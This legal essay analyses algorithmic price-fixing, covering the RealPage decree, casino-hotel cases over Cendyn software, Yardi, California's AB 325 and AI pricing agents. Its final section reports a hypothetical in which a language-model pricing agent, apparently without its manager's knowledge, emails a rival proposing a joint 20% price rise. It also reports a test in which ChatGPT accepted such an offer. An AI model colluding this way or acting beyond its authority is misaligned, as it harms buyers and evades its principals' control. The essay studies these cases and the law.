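RealPage trained AIRM's models of supply and demand on millions of past leases and applications. It retrained them three or four times a year and applied them to every AIRM customer. Each night, the software recommended a rent for every floor plan, such as the one-bedroom apartments in a building. It found similar buildings nearby, worked out the range of their rents, and estimated how many leases the landlord would gain or lose at each price. It could recommend an increase because competitors' rents had risen, even if the building was filling as planned.

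The software then set a price for each apartment and lease length. If many leases were due to expire in twelve months, it might set a higher rent for a twelve-month lease than for an eleven- or thirteen-month one, so that fewer apartments came onto the market at once. Most landlords could have the software also consider when competitors' leases expired, which RealPage strongly recommended. This step affected rents even when a landlord had rejected the software's recommendation for the floor plan.

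The software also treated high and low prices differently. If rents at competing buildings ranged from $1,400 to $1,600, it could recommend more than $1,600 but would not recommend less than $1,400, however many apartments were empty. One landlord asked why RealPage was comparing the landlord's building with others more than 100 miles away. RealPage replied that without those distant buildings, the landlord's building would be at the top of its market, which would make it harder for AIRM to recommend increases.

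### How RealPage encouraged landlords to accept

Each morning, a building's manager could accept all the recommendations at once but had to write a business reason for each one they rejected. A RealPage pricing advisor reviewed the reasons and could take a disagreement to the manager's boss.

Landlords could also switch on "auto-accept", which by default approved changes of up to 3 percent a day and 8 percent a week, so the rent on a $1,500 apartment could rise by $45 in a day without anyone approving it. RealPage trained its advisors to persuade reluctant landlords to switch the feature on with a limit of zero, so that the advisors would later only have to get them to raise the limit.

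Between January 2017 and June 2023, landlords set rents within 1 percent of the software's recommendation 40 to 50 percent of the time, and within 5 percent more than 85 percent of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of the software's influence than it seems, because 5 percent of a $1,500 rent is $75 in either direction, and a landlord working alone might often have chosen a price in that range. Stronger evidence of the software's purpose comes from a RealPage executive, who said there was "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in landlords competing in a way that kept the industry down.

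### Pooling data and promising to follow the price

In 2023, a federal court in Tennessee let a class action by apartment tenants proceed under the rule of reason. The court described landlords that "agree to set prices based on a pool" of competitors' confidential data while reasonably believing that their competitors do the same (quoted in Hovenkamp).

Hovenkamp distinguishes pooling data from promising to charge the recommended price. A software company that collects figures from competitors and sends back combined results runs an information exchange, which is often lawful. If it also gets each customer to commit to its recommended price, the customers are fixing prices, even though each made that promise only to the software company.

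Hovenkamp believes RealPage's landlords made that commitment, but the evidence is mixed. The court described an agreement about how to set prices, and landlords departed from the recommendation by more than 1 percent at least half the time. Still, competitors can fix prices even if they charge different amounts. In *Plymouth Dealers' Association v. United States* (1960), an appeals court held that car dealers had fixed prices by agreeing on list prices, even though they then bargained with each customer.

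Herbert Hovenkamp and Thibault Schrepel's *Cartel Management Services*, due in 2027, offers a more practical test, which is whether a go-between puts coordination into effect through delegation, defaults, monitoring or inducements to comply. RealPage allegedly did all four: its auto-accept feature delegated decisions to the software and came with default limits, its advisors monitored rejections, and its paperwork made it easier to comply than to refuse. But software that uses only one landlord's data could have the same features for convenience, so a court would still need evidence that RealPage's features linked competitors.

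In its complaint, the Justice Department alleged both kinds of agreement. It claimed that landlords had unlawfully shared data through RealPage, and that each had agreed with RealPage to use the software as designed, knowing that this would align rents. It separately accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-setting software.

In *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, the economist Joseph Harrington (2026) explains that a pricing company could run a cartel well because it can adjust the cartel's price as demand changes, see what each member charges, and threaten to stop serving a member that cheats. Better software also makes cheating less attractive, because a firm that leaves to undercut the others loses the software's help.

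The cartel would also be harder to prove, because customers pay such a company to discuss prices. Harrington (2024) notes that buying help with decisions can be more efficient than developing it in-house.

Harrington argues that sharing confidential data with a pricing company is not a plus factor, because the company's expertise can be worth paying for even if no competitor signs up. This answers well the common plaintiffs' argument that no firm would share such data unless its competitors did the same. But the complaint against RealPage also alleges that some landlords asked whether nearby competitors used the software before buying it, and that several preferred their competitors to use it. A firm that only wanted better pricing than its competitors would have less reason to hope they had the same tool.

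Like Sethi, Harrington would test for an agreement by checking whether the software's customers charge higher average prices as more of their competitors sign up. Landlords may be more likely to buy the software where rents are already rising, so the test would have to account for local demand.

### The terms of the RealPage decree

The Justice Department and RealPage filed a proposed consent decree on 24 November 2025. The table lists its main restrictions and the Department's reasons for them.

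| Subject | What the decree requires | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a rent | With narrow exceptions, no non-public data from other owners' properties | Each landlord should rely on its own data and public information |
| Training a model | Other owners' non-public data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases | To keep current and future information out of the models |
| Using rents in training | Only in the model that predicts renewals after a landlord has approved an offer | This model needs renewal offers, which are not public |
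| Geography in training | Three existing models may identify differences between states but nothing more local; other models may use only nationwide patterns | States tend to be larger than the local markets where landlords compete |
| Showing data to landlords | No non-public data from other owners, regardless of age or averaging, with a narrow exception for old surveys | To stop landlords sharing data through the software |
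| Limits on recommendations | Landlords must be able to let prices go as far below the market range as above it | To stop the software favouring increases |
| Accepting recommendations | Landlords set their own auto-accept limits, and RealPage may not reward acceptance or obstruct rejection | To keep pricing decisions independent |
| User meetings | RealPage may not lead or encourage discussion of pricing strategies or of trends based on non-public data | Landlords allegedly used these meetings to share their plans |

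Most leases last 12 months, and only about 7 percent last longer. The Department therefore treats lease data as inactive once they are 16 months old, so in practice most lease data must be older than the stated 12 months.

The decree makes two exceptions to the ban on using other owners' data to calculate rents. If a building has less than two years of its own data and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. This lets small and new landlords use the software without sharing data with local competitors. RealPage may also make limited use of surveys from before 30 September 2024, so that the ban does not disrupt parts of the software that the Department considers harmless.

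The rule about states limits the geographic patterns that RealPage's models may learn. Baker McKenzie (2025) instead describes it as a ban on giving landlords rental data for any area smaller than a state. A separate, stricter rule covers what landlords can see. Under that rule, they generally could not see even a statewide average of competitors' non-public rents.

A monitor paid by RealPage will check the company's compliance for three years and can inspect its code. The Department may extend the monitor's term by up to 18 months. The decree lasts seven years, but the Department can end it after four.

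The decree does not remove every source of similar pricing. The complaint alleged that landlords reacted alike partly because AIRM applied the same trained models to all of them. RealPage may keep using common models if it trains them on older data. If the common models caused much of the similarity in pricing, training them on older data will only partly reduce it.

RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement. It said that its software helped landlords make "informed, independent decisions" and that the settlement brought "the clarity and stability we have long sought", according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

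Perlman (2026) reports in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that a group that favours tougher enforcement criticised the deal. The Justice Department answered eight comments in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026) and stood by the terms. The settlement did not end the state lawsuits or the Tennessee class action, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*.

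### Landlords who also talked to each other

The complaint alleged that landlords also exchanged information directly. In January 2018, the landlord Willow Bridge asked its competitor Greystar how it used auto-accept, and Greystar shared its standard limits. At a RealPage user meeting in May 2021, representatives of fifteen landlords shared their plans for renewal increases and discounts in the group chat. When the discussion turned to how often landlords accepted the software's recommendations, someone from Willow Bridge asked, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation?"

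The government added six landlords to the case in January 2025. By July 2026, the Justice Department had reached proposed settlements with Cortland, LivCor, Willow Bridge and Greystar, the country's largest landlord, which manages almost 950,000 apartments. LivCor also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). A later notice proposes a settlement with Pinnacle, according to PRIA's *Feds Bust Rental Giants for Secret Price-Fixing Scheme*.

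Willow Bridge manages more than 240,000 apartments. Its settlement, the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), restricts direct contact with competitors as well as software. When setting rents, Willow Bridge may not give competitors non-public data, ask them for it or use what they provide. The ban covers calls, texts, emails, meetings, shared documents and intermediaries. It does not mention AI agents, but it applies to direct and indirect contact by any means. Willow Bridge would probably be in breach if its agent, to help set a rent, asked a competitor's agent how many apartments were empty.

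Willow Bridge also cannot agree with a competing manager, even tacitly, to use a particular pricing product. The Justice Department says this term reduces the risk that competitors will agree to use the same software. In June 2021, Willow Bridge suggested that Greystar help persuade a shared client to move all its properties to AIRM, and that the two companies coordinate with others to move more clients.

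The decree also stops Willow Bridge's own software from pooling rents and occupancy figures from different owners' buildings. Without this rule, competing owners could access each other's data just by hiring the same manager.

If Willow Bridge uses another company's pricing software, it must get a certificate that the product complies or accept a monitor. The standard rule bans models trained on other owners' non-public data, however old. But Willow Bridge may use a product that meets the terms of the RealPage decree, which allows older data. Multifamily Dive reports that the settlement involves no fine.

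### When a language model becomes a hub

Two competitors may also use the same language model. In May 2026, Daniel Glad, who leads the Justice Department's criminal antitrust enforcement, asked when such a model could be the hub of a conspiracy. *Old Crime, New Code* describes two hypothetical firms that give a model non-public data on prices and capacity and then follow its recommendations. Glad said the answer depends on what the model did with the data and whether each firm understood that its data would influence the other's recommendations. Glad stressed that this was not a preview of how the Department would bring charges.

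One firm's data could reach the other if an AI provider trains a model on it. Glad noted that most AI providers' published terms let them train on users' inputs by default. Suppose A tells its AI agent in March that it will charge $80 from June, and the provider uses that conversation to train its next model. B's agent might later repeat A's plan. This is an unreliable way to coordinate, because the new model might not appear until after June, and a single remark usually has little effect on a large model. Vendor V could create a much better channel by training a small model on A's and B's quotes alone, which would be closer to what RealPage did. A and B can avoid the problem by choosing contracts that exclude their data from training.

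Retrieval can share data faster than training. Many AI systems search a database for relevant documents and give them to the model before it answers. If V stored both firms' files together without access controls, B might ask what fasteners will cost next month and get an answer based on A's unpublished price list, even if that list was seconds old and excluded from training. This would resemble RealPage's alleged use of competitors' data each time it calculated a rent.

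Some agents also save notes in memory from one task to use in another. If V's agent learned while working for A that C would accept $80, it could use that information when advising B. Human advisors can do the same. In at least 683 zip codes, a RealPage pricing advisor was responsible for buildings run by different landlords. The decree bars these advisors from using one owner's non-public data to advise another on rents.

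If none of these routes exists, the firms share a model but no data. They may still set similar prices because the model gives similar answers to similar questions. On its own, this looks like parallel conduct and gives little reason to call the model a hub. But if A and B had agreed to use the same model to keep prices up, that would be an agreement between competitors, even if neither ever saw the other's data. According to Glad, whether firms that share a hub have formed a price-fixing conspiracy depends on whether they have such an agreement.

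### Vendor V with separate data

Suppose V's software advises A and B separately, using only each firm's own records and public information. Steel becomes more expensive, the software recommends $74 to each, and both charge it. C pays $4,000 a month more than it did at $70. But neither firm has received the other's confidential data, and both have an obvious reason to charge more. C would probably have no case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act without other evidence of an agreement.

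Keeping A's and B's data separate would not protect them if they had promised to follow V's recommendations. Suppose V tells each firm, "We will recommend $80, and your rival has promised to charge it if you do", and both agree. V needs no confidential data to arrange this. C could argue that A and B have fixed prices through V, just as it could if a person had carried the promises between them.

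### Vendor V with pooled data

Now suppose V's software uses both firms' current stock and planned prices. It recommends a price of $80 to A because B has only 200 units left. Nobody at A sees B's stock figure, but A's price depends on it.

If A and B both knew that V pooled their data, C could challenge the arrangement as an information exchange. Under the rule of reason, C would have to prove harm, and V's records might help by showing what the software recommended with and without B's data. If A and B had also let V post its recommended prices automatically, C would have a stronger claim that they had agreed to fix prices.

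If V pooled the data secretly, A could argue that it had agreed only to buy advice. Harrington recognises that a pricing company can harm competition without its customers' knowledge. This defence would fail if V's contract or sales material explained the pooling, and would weaken once A learned of it. In the UK, A could be at risk even before then, because the CMA asks what a customer could reasonably expect about where a recommendation came from.

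V could not make the pool safe just by copying the RealPage decree. RealPage trained its models on data from many landlords, but A's only competitor is B, so any competitor data in A's recommendations must come from B. V would also have to exclude any contract still in force, as RealPage must exclude active leases. The Justice Department says the right limits on non-public data depend on the industry and the facts.

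## Casino hotels: two appeals courts on the same software

Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued over the same pricing software. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, threw out the Las Vegas case in August 2025. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, revived the Atlantic City case in July 2026. Each federal appeals court's rulings bind the trial courts in its region.

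Both courts ruled at the earliest stage of a lawsuit, when the defendants ask a judge to dismiss it. The judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they make an unlawful agreement plausible, so nobody has yet had to prove how the software works.

The software company, Cendyn, acquired the product in 2019 when it bought Rainmaker. A hotel continuously sends its prices and occupancy to the main program, GuestRev, which recommends room rates at least once a day. On "autopilot", the program posts those rates itself. Employees need special permission in the software to override a recommendation. Cendyn said in its marketing that hotels accepted 90 percent of the recommendations.

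### Separate licences in Las Vegas

The Las Vegas guests claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use Cendyn's software and follow its recommendations. The trial judge found too few facts to support this, and the guests dropped the claim during their appeal. They kept a second claim, that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had together raised prices.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), Judge Carlos Bea wrote for the Ninth Circuit that an agreement breaks Section 1 of the Sherman Act only if it restrains trade in the relevant market, which was hotel rooms on the Las Vegas Strip. Each licence required a hotel to pay and Cendyn to supply software, but the hotel could still undercut its rivals, buy other software or reject a recommendation. Bea wrote that, under the guests' argument, a hotel might have to defend its room rates in court because it had hired someone to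 paint the dining room.

Bea also rejected the argument that sharing an adviser makes hotels less eager to compete. If a market research firm tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for late check-out, but each still wants the others' customers. This reasoning is sound for information about guests, but it doesn't extend well to information about rivals. A hotel that learned from the firm that its neighbour was nearly full tonight would have less reason to offer a discount.

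Judge Bea recognised this limit, writing that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information. The guests had not alleged that it did, or even that its software used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. Bea added that an agreement among hotels to follow non-binding recommendations could still be price fixing. He left open whether a firm restrains trade by independently giving an outsider binding control of its prices. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 20 April 2026.

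### What the Atlantic City guests alleged

The Atlantic City guests kept the claim that the Las Vegas guests had dropped. The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026) describes their allegations against Cendyn and casino hotels belonging to Caesars, MGM and Hard Rock. The guests alleged that the software combined each hotel's live, non-public prices and occupancy with the same data from its competitors, then produced "optimal" rates several times a day and uploaded them automatically. They also alleged that the hotels accepted these rates 90 percent of the time.

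Hotels could still change a rate, but allegedly only by using an override meant for times of "need and extreme circumstances". Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it used the override. The guests also alleged that Cendyn had told the hotels that if all of them adopted the software, it would draw on everyone's data and produce much higher prices than any of them could reach independently. In a trade publication, a Cendyn executive had advised hotels to avoid the "race to the bottom".

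A trial judge in New Jersey dismissed the case in September 2024 because the claim lacked an agreement among the hotels themselves. The hotels had signed up for the software over a period of fourteen years, they kept the final say over their prices, and the guests had not shown that the software pooled confidential data. The Third Circuit reversed that decision on 29 July 2026 in an opinion by Judge Theodore McKee.

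### Prices that rose as the rooms emptied

McKee began with parallel conduct. All the hotels were using the software by mid-2018, and their prices and occupancy then moved in similar ways. By 2019 their average daily rates had risen by about $15 to $60, and occupancy had fallen at every defendant hotel except Hard Rock, which opened only in 2018.

The guests also alleged that the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019, at prices 25 percent higher. A hotel that rented 100 rooms at $100 in 2019 would have taken in $10,000. With 95 rooms at $125, it would take in $11,875, almost 19 percent more. But consumer prices in the United States rose by about 14 percent over those three years, so inflation could explain much of the increase.

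Comparing 2017 with 2019 avoids both the pandemic and most of that inflation. Between those years, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8 percent while their room revenue rose by about 22 percent. This looks like stronger evidence of collusion, but Hard Rock's opening may have affected the figures. A new hotel can add to total revenue and leave its neighbours with more empty rooms without any collusion.

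The defendants argued that the hotels could hardly have acted in parallel because they had signed up at different times between 2004 and 2018. They relied on *Burtch v. Milberg Factors* (2011), in which the same court had refused to infer a conspiracy from lenders' decisions about one company's credit. McKee answered that some of those lenders had refused credit, some had reduced it and some had increased it. The hotels had all kept using the software and following its rates during the relevant years. A hotel that bought the software in 2004 for good reasons could still have joined a conspiracy in 2018. The court added that such software changes as it learns and as more competitors supply data, so an opportunity to collude may appear long after a hotel signs up.

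This is a sound reason not to dismiss the case, but the slow adoption still weakens the guests' claim. The film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* changed their business practices at nearly the same time, soon after receiving the same letter, which made coincidence hard to believe. The hotel guests cannot point to a similar moment when the hotels adopted the software together.

### Three kinds of plus factor

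The court then looked for plus factors: a motive to conspire, conduct against the hotels' own interests, and signs of a traditional conspiracy.

The plaintiffs alleged that the hotels had a motive to collude because they had faced years of debt and weak cash flow after the 2008 recession, in a concentrated market that new hotels could not easily enter. Motive alone is weak evidence of an agreement, because every business would like higher prices. The court had also held in earlier cases that, in a market with few sellers, evidence of motive may show only that the market suits tacit collusion.

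The same problem usually affects evidence that firms did not undercut each other, since each may expect the others to match any cut. McKee thought casino hotels were different because their guests also gamble. A guest who pays $90 for a room and loses $60 at the tables is worth more to the hotel than an empty room priced at $120. A casino hotel with falling occupancy has an unusually strong reason to cut its rates, unless it knows its competitors will keep theirs high. The court wrote that it could "think of no other explanation".

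The hotels could have had a lawful reason to raise room prices. The Las Vegas guests said that Cendyn had persuaded hotels to aim for profit instead of trying to fill every room, which Bea considered an ordinary business goal. Figures that McKee cited suggest that gambling was also becoming less important in Atlantic City. Casinos brought in about 72 percent of the industry's revenue in 2017 and 55 percent in 2019, while the share from rooms rose from 11 to 19 percent. Higher room prices would themselves increase that share, so the figures do not clear the hotels, but they show why evidence is needed on the reason for the higher prices.

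Signs of a traditional conspiracy supported the existence of a rim, an agreement among the hotels themselves. According to the complaint, each hotel understood that its recommendations used confidential data from all of them, and each knew that the others understood this too. Each could therefore follow the recommended rate with some confidence that its competitors would not undercut it. The trial judge had wanted more detail about how the software exchanged data. McKee thought this unfair, because only Cendyn had those details and the guests had not yet reached discovery, when the parties must hand over documents.

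The court also said that firms rarely have a legitimate reason to let competitors benefit from such sensitive data. Harrington objects that a firm may share its data simply to get better advice, but this objection is weaker here because Cendyn allegedly told the hotels how much they would gain if everyone joined.

### Why the final say did not save the hotels

The hotels argued that they had not delegated their prices to Cendyn because they could reject any recommendation. McKee quoted the Supreme Court's statement in *United States v. Masonite* (1942) that "prices are fixed when they are agreed upon". Conspirators who depart from the agreed price one time in ten have still agreed on it. The court accepted that the claim might fail if the hotels had routinely charged prices other than those recommended, but the 90 percent acceptance rate and the alleged obstacles to overrides suggested that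 they had not.

The 90 percent figure may prove less useful at trial because it comes from Cendyn's publicity, and a company selling software has reason to boast about how much its customers trust it. Bea also noted in the Las Vegas case that the record did not show how often those hotels had accepted recommendations.

### Spreadsheets and a man named Bob

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that filed a brief supporting the Atlantic City defendants, warned that the guests' theory could turn ordinary software into evidence of a cartel. It asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas, retailers by buying the same firm's price surveys, or manufacturers by using the same forecasting software.

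The Third Circuit agreed that competitors may use the same software. But a spreadsheet at one gas station doesn't contain the prices a rival station plans to charge, whereas Cendyn's software allegedly gathered the hotels' confidential data and returned it as recommendations. These allegedly set room rates automatically, while each hotel trusted the others not to undercut it. McKee borrowed an argument from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the FTC, that if a man named Bob may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

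This deals with the spreadsheets and most forecasting software, but less fully with the price surveys, because a survey can also pool confidential figures. In that case, the difference would have to be whether the retailers let the survey company set their prices.

### When the per se rule applies

The outcome of a software case can depend heavily on what the competitors agreed to do, as another case, *Duffy v. Yardi*, shows. Tenants in Washington State sued Yardi, which sells rent-setting software, and a group of landlords. In December 2024 Judge Robert Lasnik refused to dismiss the case and held that the per se rule applied. According to Morgan Lewis' *US District Court Denies Motion to Dismiss Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims* (2024), the tenants alleged that Yardi had invited landlords to trade sensitive data for the ability to raise rents without being undercut. The judge found it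 plausible that the landlords had accepted by signing up, because they understood they would benefit only if their competitors joined too.

The landlords had never met, but Lasnik wrote that using an intermediary "does not preclude the existence of an agreement or change its unlawful nature" (quoted in MLex's *Yardi, multifamily property managers fail to get US antitrust claims dismissed*, 2024). Earlier judges had been more cautious. Foley & Lardner's *Federal Court Applies Antitrust Standard of Per Se Illegality* (2025) notes that they applied the rule of reason to such software at this stage, as the Tennessee court did in the RealPage tenants' case.

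Courts should choose the rule using Hovenkamp's distinction between pooling data and promising to charge the recommended price. The Atlantic City guests allege that the hotels made such a promise, so if the guests proved it, they would not have to measure the harm to competition.

Plaintiffs may find it hard to prove that software pools confidential data. A judge considering a request to dismiss has to accept that allegation, but the plaintiffs later need evidence. In *Mach v. Yardi*, a parallel case over Yardi's software, a California state court ruled for Yardi without a trial in October 2025. Yardi (2025) said it won because the software does not, and by design cannot, use any client's confidential prices to make recommendations.

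*Duffy* has continued with fewer defendants. On 30 March 2026 Lasnik dismissed landlords without sufficient ties to Washington State, according to Multifamily Dive. Earlier that month, Monterose (2026) reported in *Renters Fight Yardi's Quick Win Bid In Antitrust Case* that the tenants were opposing Yardi's request for an early victory. Washington is in the Ninth Circuit, so *Gibson* binds Lasnik's court. But *Gibson* does not settle *Duffy*, because Bea did not consider a claim that competitors had agreed with each other.

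### How far the two appeals courts disagree

| | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | The hotels' separate licences raised prices | The hotels agreed with each other to follow the software |
| Competitors' confidential data | No allegation that the software used them | The software allegedly combined them |
| Acceptance of recommendations | 90 percent, according to Cendyn's marketing | 90 percent, according to the complaint |
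| Overrides | Staff needed permission | Staff needed permission, and Cendyn allegedly discouraged overrides and scored hotels on them |
| Result | Case dismissed | Case reinstated |

Lawyers disagree about whether these rulings conflict. Alston & Bird (2026) describes a split between the courts in "a nearly identical case", whereas Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) considers the decisions largely reconcilable. Arnold & Porter has the better argument on the law, because the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the hotels had agreed with each other and said that sharing confidential data might change its analysis. The Third Circuit disagrees instead with the two trial judges, in Nevada and New Jersey, who found no plausible agreement among the hotels.

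Arnold & Porter also counts the hotels' adherence to the recommendations as a difference between the cases, but the rate was 90 percent in both. Bea thought hotels might accept most recommendations because they trusted them or found it convenient, while McKee treated the same rate as a sign of agreement. How a judge interprets the rate could decide a case with little evidence of shared data.

The conflict may still interest the Supreme Court. In *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) note that the two appeals courts reached opposite results over the same product, and that the Justice Department has supported plaintiffs in such cases under both President Biden and President Trump. They also note that the Court has reason to wait, because the facts in the Atlantic City case remain undeveloped and other appeals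 courts may soon rule. Trial courts also continue to reach different results. In March 2026, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a suit against another software company, Amadeus.

Goerlich and colleagues expected the Atlantic City defendants to ask the Supreme Court to review the case. The usual 90-day deadline passed in late October, although a request for rehearing or an extension could have moved it. As of early December, there were no reports of a petition or a further ruling.

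### California's law on common pricing algorithms

California has changed its antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, to cover such software. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 325 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 325* (2025), defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term. Prices include workers' pay, and commercial terms include output, availability and level of service.

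The definition does not require the competitor data to be confidential, so software that only reads rivals' websites could count as a common pricing algorithm in California. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* contrasts this with federal law, under which courts are still deciding whether a claim can succeed without non-public data.

AB 325 prohibits people from using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if they coerce someone else to adopt the price it recommends. Using such an algorithm is not illegal in itself. The coercion rule does not mention an agreement between competitors, so a plaintiff could apparently use it without proving one.

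One draft of the bill, published by LegiPlex (2025), would have gone further and banned any pricing algorithm that used or had been trained on non-public competitor data. The final version does not define coercion. The California Assembly Democratic Caucus' *California Legislature Passes AB 325* (2025) says that senators amended the bill to make clear that liability arises only when a business "is forced" to follow the algorithm. On that reading, scoring a hotel on its overrides would probably not be enough for liability, but threatening to cancel its licence might be.

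Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that the law may add little in practice, because the Cartwright Act may already have covered conspiracy and price coercion. This is a fair point about the conspiracy rule, but the coercion rule could matter more, especially against a software company that pressures customers who have no agreement with each other.

AB 325 also makes it easier to start any case under the Cartwright Act, not just one about algorithms. A plaintiff must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible but need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. If two hotels raise their prices together, for example, a guest does not have to explain at the outset why rising wages could not be the reason. Alston & Bird (2025) expects the new standard to apply to requests for dismissal filed after 1 January 2026, even if the conduct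 happened earlier.

### The suit over petrol prices

In November 2025 California's fuel-market watchdog, the Division of Petroleum Market Oversight, sent the petrol trade a letter that quoted the new law, titled *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025). On 22 June 2026 drivers sued BP, Marathon, Walmart and other station operators over pricing software from the British company Kalibrate. Insurance Journal (2026) calls the suit "among the first" under AB 325.

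The drivers claim that stations gave Kalibrate confidential data on their costs and volumes, and that Kalibrate warned them that undercutting would start a "downward spiral". According to *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says* (Rico, 2026), the complaint also describes a "restoration" tool that helps nearly all the stations in an area raise prices sharply at about the same time. If the drivers can prove that, it would be stronger evidence than a high acceptance rate, because a station that raises its price alone risks losing customers.

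The complaint alleges that each extra cent per gallon costs California's drivers $134 million a year, a figure that covers fuel sold across the whole state, not only at the defendants' roughly 1,700 stations. No ruling had been reported by early December. California's easier pleading standard may not help the drivers because they sued in federal court, which generally applies its own pleading rules even to state-law claims.

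New York's law, in force since December 2025, is stricter but covers only residential rents. Landlords may not knowingly or recklessly set rents by following software that makes recommendations from data on prices, supply or leases it collects from two or more owners. Tenants do not have to prove a separate agreement between the landlords.

### Are two agents that exchange messages a common algorithm?

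AB 325 clearly covers one program that serves two competitors. It is less clear whether the law covers two firms' agents that come from different suppliers and send each other prices every morning.

C, the buyer, would argue that a "methodology" need not be a single program. In C's view, if both agents exchange planned prices and then quote the higher one, the two firms are using one method that relies on competitor data. A and B would answer that each firm uses only its own agent, and that communicating does not make the two agents one.

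Both sides could cite the bill's history. An earlier version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, covered processes that used "the same or substantially similar data" and performed a substantially similar function. That wording would easily have covered two different agents given the same prices. A and B could argue that legislators rejected it, and C could reply that its replacement, "any methodology", is no narrower. Because a breach can be a crime, a court might prefer the narrower reading. C's argument is strongest where the agents follow a fixed joint routine and weakest where they exchange a single message.

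The definition of an algorithm often will not matter, because if the agents' messages amount to an agreement on price, C can use the ordinary conspiracy rule. It would matter if A's agent wrote to B's, "Charge the $80 our system recommends or we will sell at cost in your best market." B might then raise its price because of the threat, and C could try to hold A liable for coercion.

### Nine prices in ten

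Suppose A and B both use vendor V's agent, accept nine of every ten prices it proposes, and quote C $80. If V keeps the two firms' data separate, the case resembles *Gibson*, and C would probably lose under federal law.

Now suppose V's brochure promises that the agent "learns from every customer's live stock and quotes". A and B would then both know that the agent uses other customers' data as well as their own, and C's complaint would be much more like the Atlantic City one. C would have a good chance of avoiding dismissal and getting access to V's logs.

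Even then, C would lack the guests' argument about gambling. A's failure to undercut B looks suspicious, but A may expect B to match any cut. C's case would therefore rest mainly on the pooled data and what each firm knew about that data.

The acceptance rate could also mislead a court. Suppose A's agent proposes ten prices, nine for orders of 10 units each and one for C's order of 1,000. If A accepts the first nine but cuts C's price from $80 to $70, its acceptance rate is 90 percent, even though it rejected the recommended price for more than nine-tenths of the units. A court should ask which prices a firm overrides as well as how many.

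If A lets the agent quote without approval, the acceptance rate is 100 percent and means very little. This arrangement is closer to binding delegation, which Bea did not rule on. A could show that it still controlled its prices by pointing to its instructions to the agent, such as permission to go down to $66 to keep C's business.

In California, V's agent would probably be a common pricing algorithm even if it used only public prices, but A and B would break AB 325 only through a conspiracy or coercion. The coercion rule poses more risk to V. For example, if V threatened to cancel A's licence unless A accepted nine out of ten prices, C could sue V without proving that A and B had agreed on anything.

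## Agents that propose a cartel themselves

An agent that writes its own messages could set up a cartel before anyone at its firm hears of it, whereas the landlords and casino hotels chose to buy pricing software and knew roughly what it did. *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?* (Asil and Wollmann, 2023) describes a hypothetical market with two sellers. The manager of one hands pricing to a large language model that can send email. Perhaps without that manager's knowledge, the model emails the other firm's manager: "Raise your prices 20% tomorrow, and I will raise mine." The other manager agrees, and prices go up.

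If two people had exchanged those emails, both could go to prison. Asil and Wollmann argue that the exchange is still a crime when a model writes the first email, and that both firms and the manager who said yes could be liable.

### An offer and a yes

In *American Tobacco v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court described an unlawful agreement as "a unity of purpose or a common design and understanding". The model and the rival's manager each pursue profit for their own firm. Asil and Wollmann reason that they share a single aim once the firms cooperate, because both firms can earn more by raising prices together. The emails show assent, which the law judges by what the parties tell each other, so it makes no difference if the rival's manager secretly plans to cheat.

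This part of the argument is sound. Two firms with different costs may disagree about the best joint price, but a pact between their sales directors is still an agreement.

In July 2023, Asil and Wollmann asked ChatGPT to play "PricingGPT", a program that maximises a company's profit. They told it that both firms would benefit if each raised prices by 20 percent, proposed that they do so, and asked for a yes or no. ChatGPT accepted, but in other sessions it replied that it had no authority to accept offers, or recommended negotiating without breaking antitrust law. The question was leading, and no real prices were at stake. The exchange still shows that a model can produce the words of an acceptance, and this step requires nothing more.

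### Can software agree to anything?

A firm might reply that software cannot make an agreement, whatever it writes. Asil and Wollmann offer four answers:

- Courts applying the Sherman Act look at the result of an arrangement more than its form.
- If software could not agree, firms could leave collusion to their software and keep the profits.
- The mathematician Alan Turing argued in 1950 that we should judge whether a machine thinks by the evidence we use for other people, namely how it responds. A court could judge whether a machine agrees in the same way.
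- Contract law already accepts agreements made by machines. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 49 states have adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms.

The first two answers explain why a court would want to find an agreement, but they don't show that existing law allows it. Turing's argument is likely to lead to a dispute about minds, which a judge would rather avoid. The contract statute is the best of the four answers and the only one that expressly covers a machine on each side.

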